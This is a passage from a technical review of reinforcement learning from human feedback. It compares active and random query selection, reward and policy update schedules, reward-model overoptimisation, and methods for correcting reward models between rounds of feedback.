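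Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue almost the opposite of what ReQueST's results suggest. They set out to explain why carefully chosen queries in earlier work often did only slightly better than random ones. They argue that many systems choose clips from a store of all past behaviour, so a clip can be very informative about the reward in general but irrelevant to anything the current policy does.

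In one demonstration, an agent had to learn to cross a square to a goal from only eight comparisons. Choosing clips from the whole store, either by ensemble disagreement or at random, mostly produced clips from places the current policy did not visit. Choosing only recent clips led to much better learning. Since random choice from the whole store also did poorly, the age of the clips seems to have mattered, not just the disagreement score.

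The same change helped in three simulated walking and running tasks. In another test, drawing 20 or 50 per cent of queries from the whole store made performance worse than using recent clips alone. Hu and colleagues' full method scored an average of 803 on one walking task with 100 comparisons, against 389 for the system they had modified. However, the full method also changed how the policy reused old experience and cut each judged clip into many shorter training examples, so query selection can't account for the whole difference. The full method also did better in a small test with 100 real preferences from two people.

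Their mathematical argument concerns the current policy. If the reward model's average error on that policy's behaviour is ε, the resulting error in its estimated long-term value is at most

ε / (1 − γ) + α

where γ is how much a reward one step later counts relative to an immediate one, and α is the error from estimating long-term value. With γ at 0.99, the first term is 100ε, so small errors in the reward at each step can add up to large ones. The bound does not mention the reward model's accuracy elsewhere, which supports spending queries on current behaviour. But for the same reason it gives no guarantee about the next policy, or about a better behaviour that the reward model underrates and the policy therefore avoids.

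Hu and colleagues leave the search for such behaviour to the policy learner, which includes a bonus for varied actions. Performance fell when they removed the bonus. This approach seems sensible because the instructor can judge new behaviour soon after the policy tries it. But the policy must be able to try new things safely, which is easier for a simulated walker than for a car.

ReQueST's results are compatible with the claim, because its test agents had to act in situations that the training policy rarely met. Queries about behaviour far from the current policy's are worthwhile if the agent will later face those situations, but probably wasted if the policy won't return to them. Daniel and colleagues made much the same point in 2015. They limited queries to the latest batch because a general acquisition function might choose outcomes that are informative for the reward model but not for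 the policy learner. Hu and colleagues note that systems avoid this problem if they always take queries from the current policy's rollouts.

### Active and random queries compared

Results differ across recent studies on how much active selection helps. In a simulated human–robot system, *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) estimates how many queries a reward model needs before it gets only 10 per cent of preferences wrong. Random selection needed 958 queries, selection by mutual information (how much an answer should reveal about the reward model) needed 563, and the study's own method needed 413. The advantage over random selection grew when the answers were noisier.

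*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) also found a clear benefit from actively choosing the examples used to train a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a piece of reasoning. Training one such model further on 256,000 examples drawn from those the active method had kept gave significantly better results than training it on the same number drawn at random from a pool of over a million. The actively chosen examples also had a consistently higher training loss, which suggests that the random sample contained more examples that the model already handled well.

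The details of the acquisition function matter in Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. They compared five ways of estimating a neural reward model's uncertainty on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 queries each. Only with mutual information did active selection match or beat random selection for all five. With disagreement variance or plain entropy, at least one of the five did worse than it would have with random queries. Plain entropy is high whenever the predicted answer is close to 50–50, including when two clips are equally good. Mutual information subtracts that kind of doubt:

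H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction)

where H is entropy. For a single label, this is equal to the disagreement score that Reddy and colleagues used.

Better reward models did not lead to clearly better policies in that study. Zhou and Biyik used the reward models from the active methods to train policies on recorded behaviour. These policies all performed similarly, either as well as policies trained on the true reward or slightly worse. The queries came from fixed recordings, so the study can't show whether active selection helps a reward model stay accurate as the policy changes.

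*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested that situation with language models. It used an online form of direct preference optimisation, in which each round collects comparisons of the current policy's own answers. Compared with random selection, active selection barely increased how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. With one judge, a small reward model called DeBERTa, active selection did worse than random. Oh and colleagues suggest that the current policy's answers are already so relevant as training data that careful selection adds little. This fits the argument about misalignment, since random queries in their system always concern current behaviour.

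The null result covers only one selection rule, though, which picks the prompts on which the policy's answers are most uncertain, then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in implicit reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a large gap means that the system already predicts which answer the judge will prefer, so the judge's choice may add little information. The experiments also used models of at most 7 billion parameters, with other models as judges.

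Active selection did have one benefit in that study. Gemma-2B, the most fragile model tested, sometimes lost much of its general ability during training on harmlessness. With random queries and a safety-focused judge, its accuracy on standard tests fell by 9.6 points on average, with large differences between runs, but it hardly changed with active queries. The effect was much smaller for two other models, so active selection may be more useful for protecting against failed training runs than for saving labels.

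Active rules can also do worse than random selection. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) trained reward models on human comparisons of chatbot answers and used each model to choose the best of eight answers to a prompt. Two larger reward models scored the choices. The study's own method made its largest gain over Selective Sampling, an active baseline, which suggests that this baseline did worse than choosing comparisons at random.

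Random queries from recent behaviour are therefore a strong default when the policy supplies new rollouts every round. Active selection seems most useful when the pool is large and full of easy cases, or when ratings are so scarce that a wasted one matters, as on a real robot. The most uncertain comparisons are often between similar clips, where human answers are close to random. Most of these experiments did not face this problem because they used programs or models as instructors. When Zhou and Biyik tried labels from crowd workers, none of the five methods predicted the labels well, which they attribute to differences in the workers' preferences.

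## Setting the order and size of reward and policy updates

An instructor's answer affects the policy only after the reward model has learned from it and the policy has trained on the updated reward model. The training schedule determines how long this takes and how far the policy can move away from rated behaviour in the meantime.

### Three schedules

At Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared three schedules on the same language model:

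- Offline: the starting policy produces all the behaviour that people judge. The reward model learns from these judgements, and the policy then trains on the frozen model.
- Periodic: after a set number of judgements, engineers retrain the reward model and then the policy. The new policy produces the behaviour for the next set.
- Continuous: every small batch of judgements leads to a small adjustment of the reward model and then of the policy.

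| Schedule | Judgements needed | Computing | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | most, since all of them concern the starting policy | one training run per model | none for instructors, who finish before the policy trains |
| Periodic | fewer | new training runs in every round | instructors wait while both models train |
| Continuous | probably fewest | small updates to both models per batch | instructors must be available throughout training |

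Terminology varies across papers. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) uses both "iterated" and "online" to mean periodic retraining. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) distinguishes updating after every comparison from updating after a large batch, and chooses large batches because updating a language model takes a lot of computation.

Periodic retraining takes a lot of computation if every round starts from scratch and keeps all earlier data. Suppose a project collects 3,200 batches of judgements and retrains every 400. The reward model then processes 400 + 800 + … + 3,200 = 14,400 batches over eight rounds, 4.5 times as many as in the offline schedule. Retraining every 200 batches raises the total to 27,200, and retraining after every batch raises it to more than five million. According to Asghari and colleagues, shorter periods give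 better results, but they also require more computation. A continuous schedule avoids this repeated training by adjusting the existing models.

The delays can be long even for small models. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy took about 35 hours on one A100 graphics processor. Human instructors would have waited most of a working day between rounds. In a continuous schedule, training may have to wait for the instructors instead. If people need ten minutes to judge a batch, 3,200 batches take about three weeks of work around the clock.

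Running the processes in parallel removes the wait, but the answers then arrive after the policy has already moved on.

### Spreading the labels over training

Christiano and colleagues (2017) used an early continuous schedule, training the agent, querying people and fitting the reward model in parallel. People supplied 700 comparisons for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. With 700 comparisons, the agents performed nearly as well on all eight robot tasks as agents trained directly on the true reward, though each result with human labels came from a single run.

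Christiano and colleagues did not spread the labels evenly. For the robots, they collected a quarter of the comparisons from an untrained policy before training began. For Atari, they collected 500 at the start, then lowered the labelling rate roughly in proportion to

5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000)

where T is the number of frames played so far. The rate halves by 5 million frames and falls to a tenth by 45 million, which puts about three-quarters of the later labels in the first half of a 50-million-frame run. They wanted a good reward model early on but also needed labels for situations that the agent would reach later. In Atari, they trained the reward model on the first labels for 200 passes before the agent started learning, because an agent that trains on an untrained reward model may learn a bad policy that it can't unlearn.

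"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also reports a test in which all the queries came at the start of training. The agent performed poorly, and human inconsistency can't explain this because a program supplied the labels. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. An untrained player loses many points and scores few, so the early clips probably contained little evidence about scoring.

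The contractors did not keep to the planned schedule. Christiano and colleagues attribute irregular progress on one robot task to a contractor who labelled at unusual times. They also suggest that uneven labelling may have concentrated the Atari labels in a few kinds of situation. This could be one reason why a set of human labels was often only as useful as a program-generated set 40 per cent smaller.

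A full set of Atari labels took about five hours to collect, or $36 of work at the US minimum wage, and a training run cost about $25 in computing. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. The balance between labeling and computing costs depends on the task, since judging a long answer from a language model takes much longer than comparing two clips of a game.

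### Weekly retraining of a language model

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a periodic schedule that researchers at the AI company Anthropic used with language models of up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. About once a week, the researchers mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, trained new reward models and policies, and gave the crowdworkers the new policies to talk to.

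They did this partly because the initial model, like the untrained robot hand, rarely produced excellent examples. *RLHF Deciphered* says that a reward model trained only on such output gives miscalibrated scores at the high end. The weekly policies produced the missing examples. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models. A controlled comparison with equal amounts of data supported this finding, so the improvement did not come only from having more comparisons.

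*RLHF Workflow* (2024) credits this project and Meta's LLaMA-2 with showing that repeated collection works, but notes that neither made its data, models and training details fully public.

### How far the policy moves between updates

Bai and colleagues also measured how long a policy could train on a frozen reward model. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained the policy on one reward model and scored the results with the other. The two models' scores agreed well up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores, which means the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to that model.

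The safe distance may have been shorter than this suggests. Both halves of the data came from the same policies and crowdworkers, so the two reward models probably shared some errors that comparing their scores wouldn't reveal. Larger reward models were more robust, so 150,000 doesn't apply to other systems.

For much of training, the gain in predicted reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The first unit of divergence therefore gains as much as the next three together. As a round gets longer, each additional point of predicted reward requires a larger move away from the rated behaviour.

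Engineers can limit this movement in several ways, and the choice of reference policy matters. The usual KL penalty in RLHF restricts the total distance from the starting model, while REPS restricts only the size of each step. Asghari and colleagues penalise distance from a moving reference, which they call an anchor. It is a running average of the policy's parameters θ:

anchor_new = η × anchor_old + (1 − η) × θ_new

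With η at 0.99, for example, the anchor reflects roughly the last hundred updates. Penalising distance from it limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can eventually move. That suits a continuous schedule, in which people keep rating the policy's new behaviour. With a frozen reward model, a moving anchor would let the policy drift far beyond the behaviour that people had rated.

### Which data and models to carry into the next round

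Wolf and colleagues tested the choices within a periodic schedule. They ran four rounds and collected comparisons on 1,000 prompts in each. A reward model with 7 billion parameters served as the simulated instructor, and the reward models under test had 70 million or 160 million. The KL penalty subtracted only 0.02 from the reward at a divergence of 200, which was weak enough to let the policies move far from their starting point. They ran most configurations eight times.

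Each new reward model can be trained on only the latest comparisons, on all comparisons so far, or on a sample from all rounds that keeps the total at its original size. In one comparison of these options, using all the data worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. Sampling did slightly better than using only the latest data, and ensuring that the sample covered every prompt made little difference.

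All three methods avoided the failure of the first round, in which the true reward collapsed and became negative beyond a divergence of about 200. The version that used only the latest data avoided it even though its fourth reward model learned from no more comparisons than its first, so fresh comparisons helped even without a larger dataset. Keeping all the data may have worked better simply because the reward model had four times as much data by the fourth round.

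Keeping everything also costs more to train. Over four rounds, the reward models process 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 sets of comparisons instead of four. Wolf and colleagues therefore tried to reuse the old reward models instead of the old data:

| What the policy trains on | Extra cost | Result with small reward models |
|---|---|---|
| latest reward model only | none | clear improvement over the first round |
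| average score of all reward models so far | every model must score every answer | about the same |
| lowest score from any reward model so far | every model must score every answer | worse than keeping all the data |
| one model with averaged parameters | almost none | about the same, slightly different at medium divergence |

With the 160-million-parameter reward models, the average and lowest scores improved considerably and nearly matched those from keeping all the data. The better choice therefore depends on the size of the reward model, and the sizes tested were tiny by current standards.

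The policy's starting point in each round made a large difference. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable. Continuing from the latest policy was the worst, because a policy that had learned to exploit one reward model often couldn't recover under the next. These policies overoptimised again in the second round, and their average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues link this to a loss of variety in the answers, which leaves reinforcement learning with few alternatives to reward.

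A compromise was to begin each round partway between the previous round's starting and final parameters. Results improved steadily from round to round, and the method worked better with the larger reward models, but it did not fix the runs that had gone most badly wrong. Restarting each round from the original model means the policy must relearn what the last one had learned, and it limits how far the policy can improve before the round ends.

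Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained in the fourth regardless of the choices made. The experiments do not show whether more rounds would remove it.

These results seem to contradict the straight-line example, in which keeping all the old ratings stopped the policy at the wrong force. They also differ from the practice of Christiano and colleagues, who trained their Atari reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels so that new labels would carry enough weight. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, the model no longer used the first 2,500.

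Part of the explanation is probably that a neural network can fit good and bad regions at once, while a straight line has to compromise between them. The restarts may matter too, because a policy that returns to the original model every round passes through the old behaviour again, so the reward model must still be accurate there. A policy that continues from its latest version may never return to that behaviour. Wolf and colleagues compared the three kinds of data only with restarts, so their results don't show which data a continuing policy needs.

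### Relabelling stored experience

Some policy learners store past experience and train on it many times, so they need less new experience. Each stored step includes the reward it received at the time, which becomes outdated when the reward model changes. Suppose the first reward model gave a sideways move +2 and the current one gives it −1. If half the stored examples have the old reward and half have the new one, the learner estimates the move's average reward as +0.5 and continues to favour it, even though the current model scores it as bad.

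Christiano and colleagues avoided most of this by choosing policy learners that use only recent experience. Such learners cope better with a changing reward but need much more practice. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) instead keeps the stored experience and recalculates the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes, which takes some computing but no new labels.

In the simulated walking tasks, a program compared clips every 20,000 training steps. The system then retrained the reward model and used it to relabel all the stored experience. With 1,400 comparisons, the agents performed as well as the same learner trained on the true reward. A version of the 2017 method did not match its own learner trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 comparisons.

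That comparison involves more than relabelling, because Lee and colleagues also let the agent explore before the first query, rewarding it for reaching situations unlike those it had already visited. This gave the instructor more varied behaviour to compare. They tested the two parts separately on a four-legged walker, with ten runs per version. Relabelling alone improved performance significantly, and adding early exploration improved it further.

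Some robot-arm tasks needed far more feedback, up to 50,000 comparisons. At the three to five seconds each that Christiano's contractors took, these would take 40 to 70 hours. The tests with human instructors used only 50 to 200 queries each, and the researchers did the judging themselves.

Relabelling also gives engineers a reason to keep early ratings. The current reward model has to score behaviour from early in training, and without those ratings it may replace outdated rewards with inaccurate ones. Language-model training often avoids this problem because the policy writes new answers for each update and the current reward model scores them.

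### Continuous updates on a 9-billion-parameter model

Asghari and colleagues used a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics. A reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices simulated the human rater. It scored two answers, used the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the scores into a probability of preferring each answer, and picked one at random with that probability.

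Prompts came in batches of 64. The periodic schedule retrained every 400 batches, or 25,600 choices, with both models restarting from their initial parameters and all earlier choices kept. In the continuous schedule, each batch went through these steps:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each of the 64 prompts.
2. The simulated instructor compares two of the 16.
3. The reward model makes one update from the 64 choices.
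4. The policy makes two updates with the new reward model's scores, first on answers to these prompts and then on answers to 64 others that need no judgement.

In the fourth step, the training signal for an answer Y paired with another answer Y′ is

p − ½ + ε

where p is the reward model's predicted probability that the instructor prefers Y. A positive signal makes Y more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Each pair enters its update twice, once in each order.

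Without the small positive number ε, performance collapsed after some number of batches, as it had in earlier continuous methods. Engineers can return to a version saved before the collapse or use a lower learning rate to delay the collapse, but both approaches gave worse results than the final method. Adding ε, which Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge, prevented the collapse without the need for a lower learning rate.

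If p is 0.7, the two signals are +0.2 and −0.2, and adding a constant ε of 0.05 (an invented value) changes them to +0.25 and −0.15. It isn't obvious why this should help, because in standard policy-gradient theory, adding the same constant to every signal has no effect on average if the answers are a fair sample of what the policy would write. But the system collected answers by drawing each token (a word or part of a word) from only the five most likely, so they were not a fair sample. Lowering the probability of these answers can shift probability to tokens that the system never samples and the instructor never judges. A positive constant shifts probability back towards the sampled tokens, which may be what prevents the collapse.

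The best version also chose which pairs of answers to send to the instructor. To measure uncertainty, Asghari and colleagues added an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model, which increased its size by less than 5 per cent. From the 120 possible pairs of 16 answers, the system sent the pair for which the ensemble's predicted probabilities varied most. When the task was to classify a comment as positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

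The performance measure was the average probability, over 1,000 new prompts, that the simulated instructor would prefer the trained model's answer to the original model's. With fewer than 20,000 choices, continuous updates with selected queries performed as well as the offline schedule did with 200,000. Continuous updates with random pairs also did much better than offline training, so the schedule and the query selection each account for part of the gain.

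Query selection had barely helped Oh and colleagues, whose online training also used the current policy's answers. One difference is that their method had no separate reward model. Asghari and colleagues tried versions without one, which did better than offline training but were not competitive with the full method.

The tenfold saving was measured under favourable conditions. The simulated instructor followed the same Bradley–Terry formula that the reward model assumes, kept a constant standard, and answered immediately. Asghari and colleagues developed all the methods by trial and error and deliberately left out some of the detail needed to reproduce them, so other groups can't easily check how much of the result depends on the settings.

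The larger claim, a 1,000-fold saving at a million choices, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted each method's results with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

where w is the win rate after n choices, and a and b are fitted constants. The claim requires the offline curve to hold up to a billion choices, 5,000 times as many as in the experiment. It is also very sensitive to b. If the saving is tenfold at 20,000 choices, it reaches about 1,000-fold at a million only if b is roughly 2.2 times as large for the continuous method as for the offline one. If the ratio were 1.8, the saving would be about 230-fold.

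### Reward learning as a two-level problem

All these schedules fit the reward model to the behaviour already collected, then train the policy. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, argue that this leaves something out. Each change to the reward model also shifts the behaviour on which it has to be accurate. They write the task as two nested problems:

```
upper level    choose reward parameters ν to maximise G(ν, θ*(ν))
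lower level    θ*(ν) = policy parameters with the highest
                       predicted reward under ν
```

G measures how well the reward model does on rollouts from the policy that it produces. If U(τ) is the score for a rollout τ, and ρ(τ) is the probability that the policy produces τ, then G is the sum of U(τ)ρ(τ) over all rollouts, apart from an optional penalty on ν. Both factors depend on ν, so the product rule gives a gradient with two terms:

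∇G = E[∇U(τ)] + E[U(τ) ∇ log ρ(τ)]

Ordinary retraining uses only the first term, which improves the reward model on the current rollouts. The second term describes how a change in the reward model would alter the rollouts. Periodic and continuous schedules respond to a change in the rollouts only after it has happened.

The second term is hard to compute because it depends on how the best policy shifts when ν changes. Computing it exactly requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every policy parameter. This matrix has 10,000 entries for the 100-parameter policy of Daniel and colleagues' simulated arm, but would have about 8 × 10¹⁹ for a policy with 9 billion parameters, so any practical version needs an approximation.

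Another problem is that, in the version for human comparisons, G measures how accurately the reward model predicts the instructor's choices rather than how well the agent behaves, because U is the log-probability that the model gives to the instructor's choice. The best achievable average score is −0.33 if instructors agree on a pair 90 per cent of the time, but −0.69 if they choose at random because both rollouts are equally good. Taken literally, the second term therefore favours a policy that produces an obvious mixture of good and bad rollouts over one whose rollouts are all excellent.

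Even so, the method needed up to 63 per cent fewer samples than existing methods, including PEBBLE, in the reported experiments. These covered one simulated walking task and two robot-arm tasks, with results averaged over five runs. Simulated instructors made all the comparisons, with some mistakes and short-sightedness deliberately added.

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that their algorithm converges, in the sense that the average squared size of ∇G shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T updates of the reward model. A hundred times as many updates reduces the typical gradient by a factor of ten. The proof makes several assumptions:

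- The reward is bounded, and small changes in the parameters cause only small changes in the reward, the policy and the gradients.
- Each reward model has a single best policy, and gradient steps can reach it without getting stuck at a worse one.
- The algorithm receives exact gradients, whereas a real system has to estimate them from a limited number of rollouts.

The second assumption suits policies that store a separate probability for each action in each situation, but neural networks generally don't satisfy it. Even when every assumption holds, the result guarantees only a point where small changes to the reward model no longer improve G, and a much better reward model may still exist.

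For ordinary repeated retraining, Wolf and colleagues instead define success as reaching a stable reward model, meaning one that stays the same when retrained on the behaviour of the policy it produces. Retraining is known to converge quickly to such a model if the training loss is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with one lowest point), and if a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in behaviour. Policy training often violates the last condition. In the straight-line example, a slight change in slope from positive to negative sends an unrestricted policy from one end of the range to the other. Limiting how far the policy moves in each round makes such jumps smaller but doesn't ensure that the reward model becomes stable.

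## Correcting the reward model between rounds of feedback

When the policy has changed and nobody is available to rate its new behaviour, an engineer can still give more weight to the old comparisons that are most like what the policy does now when fitting the reward model. Statisticians call this importance weighting.

### Weighting old comparisons

As before, π₁ is the policy whose answers people compared, and πᵢ is the current policy, on whose answers the reward model now has to be accurate. If a labelled pair has probability P₁ under the old policy and Pᵢ under the new one, then

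Σ Pᵢ × loss = Σ P₁ × (Pᵢ / P₁) × loss

where the sums run over all possible labelled pairs. Multiplying each old pair's loss by w = Pᵢ/P₁ therefore gives an estimate of the average loss on new pairs, without any new pairs.

The probability of a labelled pair is the product of the chance of the prompt x, the chances that the policy writes answers a and b, and the chance that the instructor makes the recorded choice. Only the two middle factors depend on the policy, so the others cancel:

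w = [πᵢ(a|x) / π₁(a|x)] × [πᵢ(b|x) / π₁(b|x)]

This assumes that the instructor's choice between two given answers stays the same as the policy improves. The assumption holds better for comparisons than for ratings, but not perfectly.

If the current policy is 1.5 times as likely as before to write one answer and 0.4 times as likely to write the other, the pair's weight is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. The pair therefore counts less than one whose probability hasn't changed.

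Long answers cause trouble because the ratios multiply over every token. Suppose both answers have 200 tokens and the current policy makes each token about 2 per cent likelier, a mean log ratio of 0.02. The weight is then

w = exp(400 × 0.02) = exp(8) ≈ 2,981

With a mean log ratio of −0.02, it would be about 0.0003. A barely noticeable change in the policy can therefore make one pair count millions of times as much as another.

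By a standard estimate, a weighted set of examples is worth (Σw)² / Σw² equally weighted ones, where w is the weight of each example. If one pair in a set of 1,000 has a weight of 2,981 and the rest have a weight of 1, the set is worth about 1.8 equally weighted comparisons. An average computed with these weights is still right on average, but it depends mostly on a single human choice.

The usual remedy is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power η between 0 and 1. With η at 1 the correction is complete but very noisy, and with η at 0 there is no correction.

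### Retraining in stages

Ackermann and colleagues built this into a method called off-policy corrected reward modelling. In principle the reward model needs new weights after every policy update, which would take far too much computing, so they work in stages:

1. Train the reward model on the old comparisons, all equally weighted.
2. Train the policy on this reward model for 100,000 samples.
3. Compute the current policy's probability for every answer in the old comparisons, and retrain the reward model with the resulting weights.
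4. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, reset the policy learner's estimate of average reward, and return to step 2.

Shorter stages gave worse results, possibly because the policy learner's estimate of average reward is inaccurate for a while after each reset.

The experiments covered two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests. An 8-billion-parameter reward model served as the simulated instructor, labelling the training pairs and also scoring the results. The win rates below are the percentage of prompts on which this model scored the trained policy's answer above a reference answer, so they don't measure human preferences.

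The main baseline was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with a frozen reward model. The others were DPO and a version of DPO that gives more weight to answers the current policy is likely to write.

| Task and policy | Before training | DPO | Weighted DPO | PPO | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 43.7 | 47.0 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
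| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 76.1 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 64.8 | 64.5 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 70.3 | 71.5 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 12.4 | 10.9 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 67.6 | 64.5 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

(The 6.9B policy used GRPO, a related algorithm, in place of PPO.)

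Three-stage training beat PPO in every row, clearly for summaries and by about three points for the chatbot. Only the first row averages several runs. When GPT-4.1 nano both labelled and judged the summaries, the win rate rose from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4% with three-stage training. The extra reward-model training made runs take about a fifth longer than with PPO alone.

It is much less clear that the weights are responsible. In the language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues set η to 0.001, which turns a weight of 2,981 into 1.008. Even a pair that had become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely would have a weight of about 0.9. The retrained reward model therefore learned from almost the same data as the first, in almost the same proportions.

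A test of the method's separate parts, using single runs on the summary task, supports the same conclusion. PPO won 59.6 per cent of the time. Moving the KL reference while keeping the first reward model raised this to 67.5. The full method reached 68.6 with two stages and 71.7 with three. The difference between 67.5 and 68.6 is smaller than the spread between repeated two-stage runs in the main experiment, which was nearly three points. Much of the gain may come from letting the policy move further in controlled steps. Weakening the KL penalty in ordinary PPO also helped, but less.

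The small experiment with two-dimensional actions is better evidence for the weighting itself because it used the weights without flattening. In that experiment, the policy came close to the best possible reward after three stages, while ordinary PPO stalled.

### When the old data don't cover the new behaviour

Weighting can only change how much each existing comparison counts. In the earlier grip example, the line fitted to the ratings at forces of 0, 1 and 2 had a slope of 8. Putting nearly all the weight on the two higher forces lowers the slope to 7, which is closer to the true slope of 6 at a force of 2. But no weighting of these three ratings gives a slope below 7, so the predicted reward still rises with force and the policy still goes past the optimum at 5.

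Language models avoid this problem in theory because they give every possible text some probability, so the ratio always exists. But a finite dataset can still miss answers that the current policy favours. Ackermann and colleagues had 278,496 pairs of answers, which would almost certainly contain no example of a kind of answer that the starting policy wrote once in 100 million attempts. The method also needs the old policy's probability for each answer, so it can't use comparisons of text from unknown sources.

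### Labels from agreement among answers

The current policy's own outputs cover its new behaviour by definition, and they are easy to produce. But they have no human ratings, so their usefulness for correcting the reward model depends on what replaces those ratings.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) retrains the reward model using agreement among the policy's own answers. After an ordinary round of RLHF, the policy writes ten answers to each instruction, and a second language model groups the answers that mean the same thing. If the largest group holds at least half of them, the system creates an artificial comparison in which the group's answer with the highest predicted reward is preferred to a random answer from outside the group. The reward model then trains on the human and artificial comparisons together, and the policy trains again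 with the updated reward model.

Artificial comparisons that prefer the majority answer can correct the reward model's errors when the policy is usually right. If nine answers give the correct date of a battle and the reward model overrates a tenth that gives the wrong one, the comparison lowers the wrong answer's score. But overoptimisation makes the overrated behaviour common. Once most answers share a fault, the comparisons favour it and strengthen the reward model's mistake.

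The labels were also weak. They matched a simulated annotator's choices 59 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent when the existing reward model ranked two answers directly. If errors were equally likely in every pair, a label that is right 59 per cent of the time would carry only about 0.02 bits of information. Preferred answers averaged 510 characters, against 449 for the others, so the new data could reinforce a preference for length. The threshold also rejected most open-ended requests, where agreement is weak evidence of quality.

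The method raised the win rate against a reference model, as judged by humans, from 55.1 to 57.4 per cent. The test had 805 instructions, so sampling error alone is nearly two points on each figure. When Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented the method, it did worse than plain PPO in three of the four settings they tried.

Lang and colleagues also tested a version without artificial labels. It trains the reward model to represent only what two answers to the same instruction have in common. This can adapt the reward model to the policy's new style but provides no evidence about which answer is better. This version's win rate with human judges was 56.5 per cent.

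### Labels from the reward model itself

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, give the reward model an extra input, the policy's hidden states (the internal numbers the policy computes while processing an answer). They found that two answers with the same preference label have more similar hidden states than two with different labels. Their method, R2M, updates a small part of the reward model after each policy update. For every prompt, it takes the answers with the highest and lowest predicted rewards and treats the pair as if a human had compared them.

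The hidden states add new information, but the label always matches the reward model's current ranking, so training on a pair can only widen the gap between its two scores. If the reward model gives a bad answer 8 and a good one 5, the next update moves those scores further apart. The error could shrink only through what the model learns from other pairs.

Huang and colleagues report that adding R2M to a reinforcement learning algorithm increased its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a set of general instructions, by 5.2 to 8.0 per cent. R2M needed no extra labels and little extra computing.

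SAVE, a later method from *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), is meant to choose its labels more carefully. It adds a second output to the reward model that estimates the average reward of the current policy's answers to a prompt. The policy writes 16 answers, the system discards those that score too close to this estimate, and training pushes the remaining scores further above or below it. Early in training, the system keeps only the answers that score furthest from the estimate.

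An example from the SAVE paper shows why the anchor helps. The prompt asked for the topic of a passage about early colour film. The answers "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography" are both correct, and they scored 7.469 and 7.719. Pairing the highest and lowest scores, as R2M does, would teach the reward model that one answer is better. Both scores are above the anchor of 5.375, so SAVE counts both answers as good and creates no false preference between them.

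The best version of SAVE raised a reward model's average accuracy on six standard tests from 76.0 to 77.3 per cent, while further training on existing preference data raised it to 76.4. Pairing the extremes gave no real improvement, and replacing the learned anchor with the answers' average score lowered accuracy to about 69. Accuracy reached only 76.5 when the policy stayed fixed.

Policies trained with SAVE also improved. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, a 4-billion-parameter policy won 31.9 per cent of comparisons before training, 30.2 per cent after training on the fixed reward model and 33.5 per cent after training with SAVE. A fresh policy trained on the finished reward model did about as well, at 33.9 per cent, unlike the fresh Atari agents that exploited frozen reward models. In the same tests, R2M produced smaller gains, and with a weaker policy it lowered two of the three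 scores. A language model did all the judging, and the six accuracy tests use fixed answers, so neither result directly measures the reward model's accuracy on what the policy now writes.

SAVE's labels still come from the reward model's own scores, so SAVE probably works by extending already reliable judgements to similar, less certain cases. If the reward model confidently overrated an answer, the score would land far above the anchor, and training would push it higher. Wang and colleagues argue that policy training supplies useful hard examples because it steers the policy toward the reward model's errors, but their proof assumes that the loss rises with those errors. When the reward model is confident in a mistake, a loss computed from its own scores may hardly rise.

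### Reusing what people wrote

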